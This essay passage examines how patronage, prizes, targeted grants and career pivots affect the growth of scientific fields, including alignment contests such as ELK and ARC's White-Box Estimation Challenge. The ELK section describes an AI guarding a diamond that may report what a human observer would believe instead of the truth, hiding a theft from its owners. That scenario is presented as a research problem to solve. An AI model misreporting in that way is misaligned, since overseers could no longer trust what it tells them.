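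Forman and Kevles agree on most of the facts but differ over what to compare them with. To show that military money diverted physics, Forman needs some idea of what physicists would have studied without it, but there would also have been far fewer physicists. Kevles can point to growth in many branches of physics, but the field could have grown in all of them and still favoured one. Military and civilian research are also hard to separate. Physics Today reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's money in the 1950s went to nonmilitary research, but the Navy expected to benefit from that work too. Nearly a quarter of a century after the Soviet Union's collapse, an essay in the online magazine Berfrois observed that historians were still attacking each other over the question.

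In computing, too, people disagree about how much military funding shaped the research. The historian Paul Edwards argues that military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's idea of interactive computing. By contrast, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the founders of artificial intelligence were "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the Cold War's money to their own obsessions. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if the field was the military's servant, it had "a wildly indulgent master". Minsky claimed that money from the Commerce or Education Department would have been more corrosive than military money.

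The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 allows a rough test of these views. After it required ARPA to hold computer scientists to military needs, the agency's computing office moved much of its budget from basic research to what the Pentagon called exploratory development, and researchers complained of being restricted. The amendment should have changed very little if ARPA had been holding them to military needs all along, so before the law they had probably been as free within their projects as they remembered. They had much less say over how large the field became or which universities led it, because both depended on how much the Pentagon was willing to spend and whom its programme managers knew.

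## What prizes do to the growth of a field

Weaver, the Navy and ARPA had to guess which scientists would succeed, whereas a patron who offers a prize pays only for results. Some prizes, like the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal, honour past work, and may draw people to a subject by raising its prestige. Others are announced in advance for whoever solves a stated problem, which gives people a specific goal. Most of the statistical evidence is about prizes for past work.

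### Do medals make a topic grow?

Scientists might take a prize as a sign that a topic is worth joining, or that the best work on it is over. To find out which reaction is more common, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, the first of them before the award.

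They then matched each prizewinning topic with five topics from the same discipline that had not won a prize. The two groups had to be statistically indistinguishable on six measures in each of the ten years before the award. The table shows the gap between the two groups ten years after the award.

| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics, ten years after the prize |
|---|---|
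| Papers published per year | 40% more |
| Citations per year | 33% more |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% more |
| Scientists who kept publishing on the topic | 55% more |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | 37% more |
| Star scientists (the most cited 5% of the discipline) working on it | 47% more |

The percentages come from differences between logarithms. If Y is the yearly number of papers on prizewinning topics and M is the average for their matches, the gap is ln Y − ln M. After ten years the gap was 0.335, and e^0.335 is about 1.40, so prizewinning topics had about 40% more papers than their matches. The gap widened gradually, so its average over the decade was smaller, roughly 24% for papers and 23% for new entrants.

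Slightly under half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time. The rest had presumably worked on something else before, so they are the group in the data most like the recruits patrons want. But results varied a good deal around the averages. About 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew the topics they were matched with, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

None of this proves that the prizes caused the growth, and Jin and colleagues describe their results as statistical associations. Their matching can only account for differences that appear in the publication record. Suppose two chemistry topics have each produced 100 papers a year for a decade, and a researcher in one has just found a much cheaper way to run its main experiment. The topics would look the same in the data, but experts on a prize committee would know about the new method and might well honour that topic,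 which would have grown faster even without the prize.

The gap opens in the year after the award, as we would expect if the award matters. But a scientist who takes up an unfamiliar topic because of a prize will seldom publish on it within a year, so some of the earliest growth probably came from people who were already moving into the topic.

Extra grants are a less likely explanation, at least in medicine. Jin and colleagues looked separately at 2,853 prizewinning topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Before the prize, these topics had no more grants than the topics they were matched with, and their funding stayed roughly flat afterwards, yet they grew faster. Other funders may have behaved differently.

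Fields grew most after prizes for recent work. The amount of prize money was much more weakly associated with growth. Prizes for recent work may direct attention to new opportunities, but young topics also have more room to grow. Anyone endowing a prize should probably focus more on honouring new work than on the amount of money.

The main difficulty in applying these results to a nascent field is that the topics already existed. Each had a publication record going back ten years, including at least ten papers by a scientist eminent enough to win a prize. The results therefore suggest that a prize can help an existing research area grow, but they provide little evidence about whether it can start one. They also do not show how much of the growth was new to science as a whole, since researchers who join one topic may be leaving another that needed them more.

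### What Fields medallists do next

A medal also changes what its winner is free to do. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) studied this effect among winners of the Fields Medal, which goes every four years to mathematicians who are under 40 or only just 40. The age limit and the small number of medals exclude many mathematicians whose work is as good as the winners'. Oded Schramm, who would almost certainly have won in 2002, was born about three weeks too early to be eligible.

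Borjas and Doran used such near misses as a comparison group. They listed mathematicians who had won one of six other leading prizes but not the Fields Medal, and kept the 43 whose early work other mathematicians had cited most. Between the ages of 20 and 39, these contenders and the 47 medallists both published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. Their papers were also cited less on average, and they took on slightly fewer doctoral students.

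Two of the six prizes, the Abel and the Wolf, usually go to older mathematicians. This could have biased the comparison, because a contender who won one late in life may have been chosen partly for staying productive. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis without the winners of these two prizes and got similar results.

Part of the fall in medallists' output came from their exploring unfamiliar fields. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields, and Borjas and Doran counted a paper as unfamiliar if it lay outside its author's two main early fields and the 15 fields most closely related to each. Before the medal year, about 5% of papers by both medallists and contenders were unfamiliar. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists.

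They estimated how much working time medallists lost by moving to unfamiliar subjects. The medal raised the chance that a paper was on an unfamiliar subject by about 15 percentage points. At four papers a year, that is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 extra papers of this kind. Each took about 0.2 years longer to prepare, so the medallist lost 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of working time annually, or 12%, which is half of the 24% fall. Leisure may explain the other half, or the invitations and duties that come with fame.

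A lower paper count isn't necessarily a loss to science. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal for work in topology and then helped develop the mathematics of chaos, which a physicist at the time thought absurdly elementary. David Mumford, another medallist, moved from pure mathematics to the theory of vision. Medallists can take such risks because nobody doubts their ability, whereas a young researcher who did the same might look lost.

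The Fields Medal seems to make its winners more likely to leave their old subjects, but not for any particular new one. Jacob Tsimerman's move to AI safety fits this pattern, although the reasons Gowers reported for it did not include the freedom that a medal brings. A patron of a new field could try to recruit winners soon after the award, but there are at most four every four years.

### Rewards for a stated problem

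In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. It wanted to record some of the hardest questions in mathematics and to remind the public that the subject was unfinished. Recruitment was not the main purpose, and any effect on it would be hard to measure, because nobody has to register before attempting a problem.

The first Clay problem to be solved was the Poincaré conjecture, about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman began work on it before the prize existed, posted a proof online in 2002 and 2003, and turned down the money in 2010. The Riemann hypothesis was 140 years old and already famous when Clay offered a prize for it, and it remained unproved until a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI in November 2026. Anyone able to solve such a problem could already expect lasting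 fame, so a million dollars probably changed few careers.

It is unusually clear when a Clay problem has been solved. Experts described each problem in writing, and mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof. Checking a proof can still be slow. Several teams spent about three years filling in the details of Perelman's argument, and the institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance before it pays. But even a sceptic who disliked Perelman or the institute would have to accept a correct proof.

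The driverless-vehicle challenges run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA) came much closer to building a field. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got as far as eight miles. The agency doubled the prize for 2005, when five vehicles completed a 132-mile course and Stanford University's won. In 2007 it moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, with other traffic. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's won.

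University robotics groups, companies, hobbyists and a high school entered DARPA's driverless-vehicle races, and several participants stayed in the field. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless-car project in 2009 and hired other veterans of the races, including Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon. That project became Waymo. David Hall, whose company made loudspeakers, entered the early races, became dissatisfied with the available sensors and designed a spinning laser scanner. Most of the vehicles that finished the 2007 race carried one.

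Many of the leaders people remember from the DARPA challenges were not new recruits to robotics. Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s, partly with DARPA's money, and Thrun was already a roboticist. Hall is a better example of someone who came from outside the field. The challenges probably did more to give existing roboticists a common deadline, and to show companies that the technology could work, than to turn outsiders into roboticists.

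DARPA's goal was easy to check. In the desert, the judges needed little more than a route and a clock. City driving was harder to judge because cars also had to obey traffic rules, but DARPA could use California's traffic laws as the standard. The agency also stopped relying on the prize alone. Before the 2007 race, it gave eleven teams development contracts worth up to $1 million each, because teams need money to build a robot well before they can win a prize.

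### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

Alignment's prizes have been smaller and harder to judge. The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded good written work on alignment in general. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called it a success after the first round, which drew more than 40 entries, and they tripled the planned payout to $15,000. According to LessWrong, successive rounds received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and people involved blamed the fading enthusiasm on the prize's lack of prestige and the time it demanded of the organisers. A prize in an obscure field gives its winners little prestige, because its reputation depends on that of earlier winners.

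The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research, offered prizes in early 2022 for work on a more specific problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and puts a screen showing the untouched room in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but the owners see nothing wrong. The problem is how to train the AI to answer their questions using what it knows.

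Two very different systems would pass the same training. One reports what is really happening, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers agree in every case that the trainers can check, so rewarding correct answers does not favor one over the other.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposed way of training the AI that survived every counterexample the center had published, even if the center could immediately think of a new one. A really promising new idea could earn $50,000. The center also said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. In that respect the contest was somewhat like Delbrück's summer course on phages, though it also paid participants for good proposals.

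One group of entrants suggested rewarding an AI for giving more varied answers. The honest system would give different answers about a real diamond and a faked picture of one, while the system that imitates human belief would give the same answer for both. But an imitator could get the same reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video. That objection was already on the list, so the best proposals of this type received only honourable mentions.

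The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and eight of those people shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded no $50,000 prizes, but gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

The judges were surprised by how many good entries they received, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches the center had already considered, and they were more similar than it had expected. The judges admitted that they had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes. They warned that failing to win was not a reliable sign that a proposal lacked value.

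The contest produced few solutions. As a way of teaching people, it cost about $1,400 per proposal, which is cheap if even a few entrants became researchers, but there seems to be no published count of how many did. The center also gave prizes to four people for ideas they had proposed before the contest. One of them, David Dalrymple, later ran an AI safety programme at ARIA, but it is hard to credit the contest with recruiting him.

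### When nobody agrees what a solution is

A winning answer to the ELK problem only had to withstand the objections that a few researchers had thought of by a certain date, whereas a proof of the Poincaré conjecture must be correct at every step. The center was open about this, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend six months on the problem still could not tell beforehand whether the judges would accept the result as an answer, and colleagues outside the field had no independent way to assess it. The prize was meant to make up for the lack of an audience able to judge the work, but it depended on the same few judges.

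Prizes have been easier to use in research on making AI more capable, because a test can decide the winner. The ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, rewards programs that solve unfamiliar visual puzzles, some of which the organisers keep private. According to ARC Prize (2024), 1,430 teams entered that year, and at least seven well-funded startups changed their priorities to work on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize on a harder version of the test. The prize fund was also much larger than ELK's, so clear scoring cannot account for all of the ARC Prize's success.

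In 2026 the Alignment Research Center, which had spent years looking for ways to predict an AI's behaviour from its internal structure, launched a contest with its own score. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how many concrete technical problems came from the principle that it should always be possible to make such a prediction at least as accurately as by running the system on random inputs. The eventual aim is to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure without waiting to see one. Random testing is poor at this. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures.

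The contest, which Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduced, deals with a much simpler case. Contestants receive the internal numbers of a small neural network that nobody has trained, and must estimate its average output over random inputs. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, scores each estimate as

error × max(0.5, C/B),

where the error is the mean squared difference from a very accurate reference value, C is the computation used and B is the budget. The lowest score wins. The final ranking uses new networks that no contestant has seen, so the judges' opinions do not affect it.

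AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first phase mostly used variations on random sampling, the approach the center hopes to replace. The organisers responded by making the networks wider and shallower, which gives the methods the center favours a better chance. They also banned several ways of doing calculations that the scoring software would not count. The measurable target attracted effort, but entrants put that effort into lowering their scores, and the organisers had to keep adjusting the target so that a low score would reflect the progress they wanted.

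The score also gave contestants a reason to keep their methods to themselves. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the published methods, cites a write-up whose author scanned 1,405 graded submissions. 864 of them scored better than the author's own, and almost none came with an explanation. A young field benefits far less from an undocumented method than from one that newcomers can study.

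The center had partly foreseen this and set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the entry that did most to improve its understanding. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* leave that decision to the center's discretion. This repeats the problem of the ELK contest on a smaller scale, because contestants again have to guess what the judges will find illuminating, although they can now also point to a score.

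The second phase offered $100,000 in prizes, in addition to $50,000 in the first, and an entrant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November 2026. It is too early to know whether any of the winners will keep working on alignment. Another contest that year, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, on understanding what happens inside AI models, did not close to entries until October.

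Contestants may not be doing most of the work. The Alignment Research Center encourages them to use AI models as much as they like and does not require them to understand the code. It wants to find out how far such tools can advance its research, a reasonable aim but one that has little to do with attracting people. Outside the contest, AI has already settled one of the center's own questions. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that analysing a computation's structure could always do strictly better than random sampling. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in a direct collaboration with the center. Stating a problem precisely enough for a fair prize also makes it easier for an AI to solve, so a patron may get an answer without bringing a new researcher into the field.

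## What studies measure when scientists change field

The Fields Medal seems to free a few mathematicians to explore other subjects, but funders usually need to persuade people without that security to change field. Economists have tried to measure how much money this takes, how well scientists do after they move, and what happens to young researchers when funding grows faster than jobs. Most of the evidence is about established scientists in biology and medicine, who leave the fullest records of grants and papers. Much less of it is about beginners, although most fellowships are meant for them.

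### The price of a small change of direction

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, awards most of its grants through open competitions, where scientists choose their own topics. It also issues calls for research on particular topics, with money set aside for each. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how scientists weigh money against staying close to their earlier work.

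Scientists applied in about 1 in 1,800 of the 20 million possible pairings of a scientist with a funding call. Myers scored how similar each call was to each scientist's past papers, using an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare topics that both share. The calls also offered different amounts of money. Myers compared how much applications rose with similarity and with money to work out how much extra money would make up for a given loss of similarity.

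Offering more money also attracts more rivals, which makes applying less attractive. When Myers accounted for the competition each scientist could expect, the estimated effect of money rose by about 70% in one version of the model, while the effect of similarity between a scientist's work and the funding call hardly changed. Similarity still mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

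Myers's main estimate is that moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. In the abstract of a 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the figure was an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Possible next projects, from nearest to farthest, are a dengue vaccine for monkeys, a vaccine against a relative of HIV that infects monkeys, and a new way of monitoring genetic changes in viruses. Each is about one standard deviation farther away than the one before, and even the last is still in virology.

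Suppose a funder wants 20 scientists to work one standard deviation further from their old research than they otherwise would. An ordinary grant pays $400,000 in its first year, close to the average in one of Myers's samples, and one applicant in five succeeds. An application is worth 0.2 × $400,000 = $80,000 on average. It would have to be worth $320,000 to compensate a scientist for the change of direction. The funder can reach that figure in two ways.

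| | Ordinary programme | Larger grants | Better odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants for 20 grants | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Grant in the first year | $400,000 | $1.6 million | $400,000 |
| Expected funding per applicant | $80,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Total cost in the first year | $8 million | $32 million | $8 million |

Giving applicants better odds of funding doesn't require the patron to spend more on grants, but it leaves only 25 applicants to choose from, so the patron has to know beforehand whom to invite. Warren Weaver did roughly this when he sought out scientists himself. However, the calculation assumes that scientists care only about expected funding, and Myers did not test a programme run by invitation.

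The estimate may be too high or too low, because the NIH does not choose its topics at random. Its staff told Myers that they often write calls for topics on which the agency has no active grants. If scientists avoid those topics for other reasons, the estimate will overstate the cost of moving. Members of Congress also ask for research on particular diseases, often ones with active lobbies and promising science, which would make the estimate too low.

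These findings are mainly about established scientists. The typical applicant in one of Myers's samples had won a first major NIH grant about eight years earlier, and new investigators made up only 20% of applicants to targeted calls, compared with 26% in the open competitions. Many of the applicants ran laboratories where a single instrument could cost more than $100,000. A mathematician has no laboratory to re-equip and might move for less money, but that is a guess. Myers's figures can't be reliably applied to a move as large as the one from number theory to computing.

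The grant money pays for research as well as attracting scientists to a topic. Myers also estimated the grants' output and concluded that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset their extra cost. Such grants are now advertised far less often in the United States. According to Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos*, the NIH used to issue as many as 850 notices a year asking for specific kinds of research, but it issued 120 in 2025 and only 14 by mid-March 2026.

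### How impact falls with distance

Scientists who do move tend to produce less influential work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, call this fall in impact the pivot penalty. To measure how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work, they compare the journals it cites with the journals that the author cited before. If a is the list of shares for the earlier papers and b is the list for the new one, the size of the pivot is

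1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The pivot is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the two lists have no journals in common. Suppose a physicist used to take 80% of references from journal A and 20% from journal B, and now takes half from A and half from a biology journal, C. Then a · b is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the lengths of a and b are about 0.825 and 0.707, so the pivot is 1 − 0.4 / (0.825 × 0.707), or about 0.31. If the physicist now cited only journal C, the pivot would be 1.

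Hill and colleagues applied the measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, and a similar one to 1.7 million American patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Papers that involved a large pivot were also harder to publish. The penalty for pivoting has grown over the past five decades and appears in nearly every field and at every career stage.

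Part of the gap could come from who chooses to move. Scientists whose research is failing have more reason to leave it, and their work might have been poorly cited in any field. The COVID-19 pandemic is a partial test, because it suddenly gave successful scientists a reason to change subject too. Papers on COVID-19 attracted a lot of attention, but their impact was markedly lower the further their authors had moved from their usual work. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025) reported that even extreme interest in the disease did not make up for the citations lost by switching.

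The pandemic is an unusual case because scientists who changed subject in 2020 had only weeks or months to learn the new one, whereas Max Delbrück spent several years moving from physics to phages. A reviewer of an earlier version of the study, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised its data but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the results, including the time it takes for rewards to arrive and changes in what journals prefer to publish, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

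For a funder, the main weakness is that the unit of analysis is a single paper. A physicist's first paper in biology is a large pivot, but if the physicist stays, the tenth may hardly be one, because by then the earlier work is biology too. The penalty therefore reflects how scientists' work fares when they enter a field, not the value of a second career. Citations are also a poor guide to work in a new field, where few people are able to cite it.

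Outsiders can do unusually well in a research area after its leader dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied areas of the life sciences in which an eminent researcher had died young. The researcher's collaborators then published less in the area, but other scientists published markedly more, drew on different literature and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader.

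These newcomers mostly came from neighbouring areas, so the result may not hold for scientists who move from one discipline to another. It still suggests that the penalty depends partly on who already controls a subject. A new field has fewer established leaders to keep newcomers out, but also fewer people who can teach them.

Scientists can also lose impact by staying with their topics when their field is changing. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows machine learning researchers after 2013, when deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, overtook older methods. Those who kept to their earlier topics published more papers, but the papers had less impact, and the loss grew gradually over the decade. This is only an association, since the researchers who adapted may have been more able or better placed to begin with. Still, scientists in a field whose methods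 are becoming obsolete may face a penalty whether they move or not.

*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) follows 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and finds that those with more varied knowledge and contacts were more likely to change research area. This breadth may make moving easier, or restless people may be more likely to acquire it. Either way, a selection committee could use it as a sign of who is likely to move.

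### What happens to beginners

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners, who have less knowledge and reputation to lose, can change subject with little disadvantage. The study used 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree.

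The distance between two subjects was measured by comparing the words that researchers in each use in their abstracts. The average move scored 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as moving from physics to astronomy. Moving from psychology to neuroscience scored 0.64.

Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower undergraduate grades. Even after adjusting for grades, test scores, demographic differences and the programme they applied to, Xiang and colleagues found that the average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. That is about eight fewer admissions per 1,000 applicants.

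The disadvantage was larger after admission. At any given time, students who had changed field by the average amount were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than students who had not changed field. The two groups had about as many publications and citations. Students who had changed field were no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited in their year, so there was no sign that a few brilliant outsiders made up for the rest.

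A reference from somebody in the new subject may help. Admission chances fell with distance about four times as steeply among applicants without such a reference as among those with one. The difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on the two alternative measures. If the effect is real, a summer course or a short research visit could help a beginner not only through what it teaches but also by providing a referee whom the new field trusts.

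The data come from one university, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim that changing subject caused the slower graduation. People who like novelty may be more likely both to change subject and to gradually abandon a degree. Xiang and colleagues could also follow the later progress only of students the university had selected, which probably makes the penalty look smaller than it would be for all applicants. The evidence on publications is weaker still, because more than a quarter of the students had no matching author in the database and the analysis treated them as having published nothing.

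Hill and colleagues counted hit papers while Xiang and colleagues counted admissions and degrees, so the penalties they found are not directly comparable. But for beginners, an average move meant a somewhat slower degree and no measurable loss of impact. This is mildly encouraging for funders of fellowships, and it fits the idea that much of the penalty for older scientists comes from leaving behind expertise and contacts.

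### Time to fail

If newcomers do badly at first, a funder that judges them after two years will conclude that most have failed. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared standard NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, to see whether giving scientists more time to show results changes what they attempt.

During the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed scientists for five years, funded the person rather than a specific project, and was usually lenient at the first review. Scientists who lost their appointment had time to wind down their work. An NIH grant was typically shorter, funded work the applicant had described in advance, and was hard to renew without results.

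Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied mainly on the NIH for funding. They weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled that of the first. They estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output by 39%, and the number of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than any they had published before the appointment, and took up more topics that were new to them. More money for the same research would probably not produce this mixture of hits, flops and new topics.

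Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." However, the comparison cannot show that patience alone made the difference, because the institute also gave its scientists detailed feedback, prestige and generous resources. Its committees may also have spotted promise in scientists that was not evident from their past papers, and weighting cannot correct for that.

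All the scientists in the study were exceptional. They had university posts and their own laboratories, and they explored new topics within biology. The Hughes institute could be lenient because it had chosen people who rarely did bad work. A funder of beginners in an unfamiliar field would find it harder to tell a slow start from a lack of ability. Long grants to untested people would probably produce more flops than the institute had, and possibly fewer hits.

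### When recruits crowd a field

Scientists also change fields because conditions in their current field have worsened. According to NBER's *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"* (2013), nearly 10% of Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in relative isolation from each other and developed different strengths, so the newcomers crowded some areas of mathematics and barely affected others.

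Borjas and Doran, in *Cognitive Mobility*, used this uneven arrival to study how American mathematicians choose their problems. On the whole, Americans moved away from the areas where the émigrés were strong, perhaps to avoid competing with them. They might plausibly have moved towards those areas instead, to learn from the émigrés and use their ideas.

The émigrés' arrival had little to do with what individual Americans wanted to study, which makes this better evidence of cause and effect than most studies of scientists who change fields. But the Americans were changing areas within mathematics, so they could stay in their departments and still use most of their training. The émigrés were also unusually strong competitors who arrived when university jobs were scarce, so beginners from another discipline might have been more welcome.

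The scarcity of jobs also hurt mathematicians already in the United States. In an earlier paper, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped most with that of the émigrés went on to publish less. Some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers made up for much of this loss, but there was no clear sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown much. A funder that brings people into a field without adding posts may therefore displace some of the researchers already there, and should subtract those displaced from its count of recruits.

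Politics can also push scientists out of a topic. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) uses Hill and colleagues' method to study scientists in the United States during the government's "China Initiative", a campaign against economic espionage that made some research with Chinese colleagues risky. It finds that scientists turned to new topics in response to the tensions. They had no grant to compensate them for moving, but staying had become more dangerous. Myers's price applies to scientists who are comfortable where they are, and those under pressure may need much less.

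### When money arrives faster than jobs

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress increased the NIH's budget by almost 15% a year, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The growth then stopped. The economist Jaffe writes in *Double research funding?* that universities had naturally responded by training more scientists and building and expanding laboratories, and that inflation then reduced the budget's real value every year. Jaffe favours more money for science but concluded that the surge had hurt American life scientists.

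When a grant budget stops growing, new grants can fall sharply, because most of each year's money is already committed to grants from earlier years. Suppose every grant lasts four years and costs the same each year, and the budget has grown by 15% a year for some time before it levels off at $100 million. In the first year without growth, the only money for new grants comes from those that have expired, so spending on new grants falls from about $30 million to about $20 million.

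| Year | Continuing grants | Money left for new grants |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | $69.5 million | $30.5 million |
| First flat year | $80.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Second flat year | $77.0 million | $23.0 million |
| Third flat year | $73.5 million | $26.5 million |
| Fourth flat year | $69.5 million | $30.5 million |

In the first year that a funder's budget stays flat instead of growing, the money for new grants falls by about a third. Established scientists with current grants barely notice at first, but anyone applying for a first grant that year is much less likely to get one.

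According to the NIH, applications also nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006, and the success rate for research grants fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Many of the extra applicants had entered the profession because of the boom. Blume-Kohout and Clack point out in *Are Graduate Students Rational?* that the expansion raised wages and employment for biomedical scientists, but that a doctorate can take six years or more. A student who started in 1999, encouraged by the new money, might have begun looking for a job in 2005, after the growth had ended.

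The average age at which scientists with PhDs won their first major NIH grant rose from about 36 in 1980 to about 42 in the late 2000s. The rise began before the NIH budget doubled, and the extra $13 billion a year did not reverse it. Universities could hire postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts much more easily than they could create permanent posts.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* argues that a slower build-up of the NIH would have cost less and avoided the worst of the disruption, because people and laboratories need time to grow. It cites an observation that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories rose no faster after 1999 than before. However, there is no similar agency that grew more gradually to compare with the NIH, and extra money can take many years to show up in published research. Even without that comparison, any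 funder that makes multi-year commitments while growing quickly will have less to offer newcomers when it stops growing, because it must keep paying for existing grants.

### Physicists who moved into neuroscience

In 1994 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, began a smaller, more targeted effort to bring people trained in physics, mathematics and computing into the study of the brain. It set up centres for theoretical neurobiology at Brandeis University, Caltech, New York University, the Salk Institute and the University of California, San Francisco. The Swartz Foundation, an electronics entrepreneur's charity, later became a partner and supported similar work at other universities.

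The centres mainly supported young researchers, who worked alongside experimental neuroscientists. These researchers could learn from the experimentalists which questions mattered and test their theories on real recordings. By contrast, the physicists in Carnegie's section during the postwar biophysics boom worked for about five years before hiring a biologist.

Tatyana Sharpee, one of the recruits, took a doctorate in physics at Michigan State University, became a fellow at the UCSF centre, and developed statistical methods for finding which features of a natural scene make a brain cell respond. She then started her own laboratory at the Salk Institute, another of the original five sites. Careers like hers show that the route worked for some people, but not how often, because fellows who went back to physics or into finance do not appear on neuroscience departments' websites.

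Some physicists were already moving into neuroscience without the foundation's help. John Hopfield's 1982 paper on networks of simple artificial neurons had interested many of them in the brain. Larry Abbott, a particle physicist at Brandeis who became a leading theoretical neuroscientist, had switched around 1989, five years before the centre there opened. For established scientists like Abbott, the centres were more a source of colleagues and students than a reason to move.

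The fellows could also find jobs in an established field afterwards. In 1994 neuroscience already had departments, journals and large government grants, none of which Weaver had found in biophysics in 1938, and the NIH's budget doubled during the centres' first decade. Part of the fellowships' apparent success may therefore be due to an unusually good academic job market for neuroscientists. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to trace every fellow and the applicants the centres narrowly rejected, much as Borjas and Doran compared Fields medallists with the mathematicians who just missed the medal.

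## How people are recruited into alignment research now

Beginners can apply for short fellowships in alignment research, and established academics can apply for project grants much like Weaver's. The field has perhaps a thousand technical jobs, in small nonprofits, AI companies, university groups and one large government institute. By contrast, the physicists who moved into neuroscience with the Sloan Foundation's help could look for work in existing departments.

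### How many people do the work

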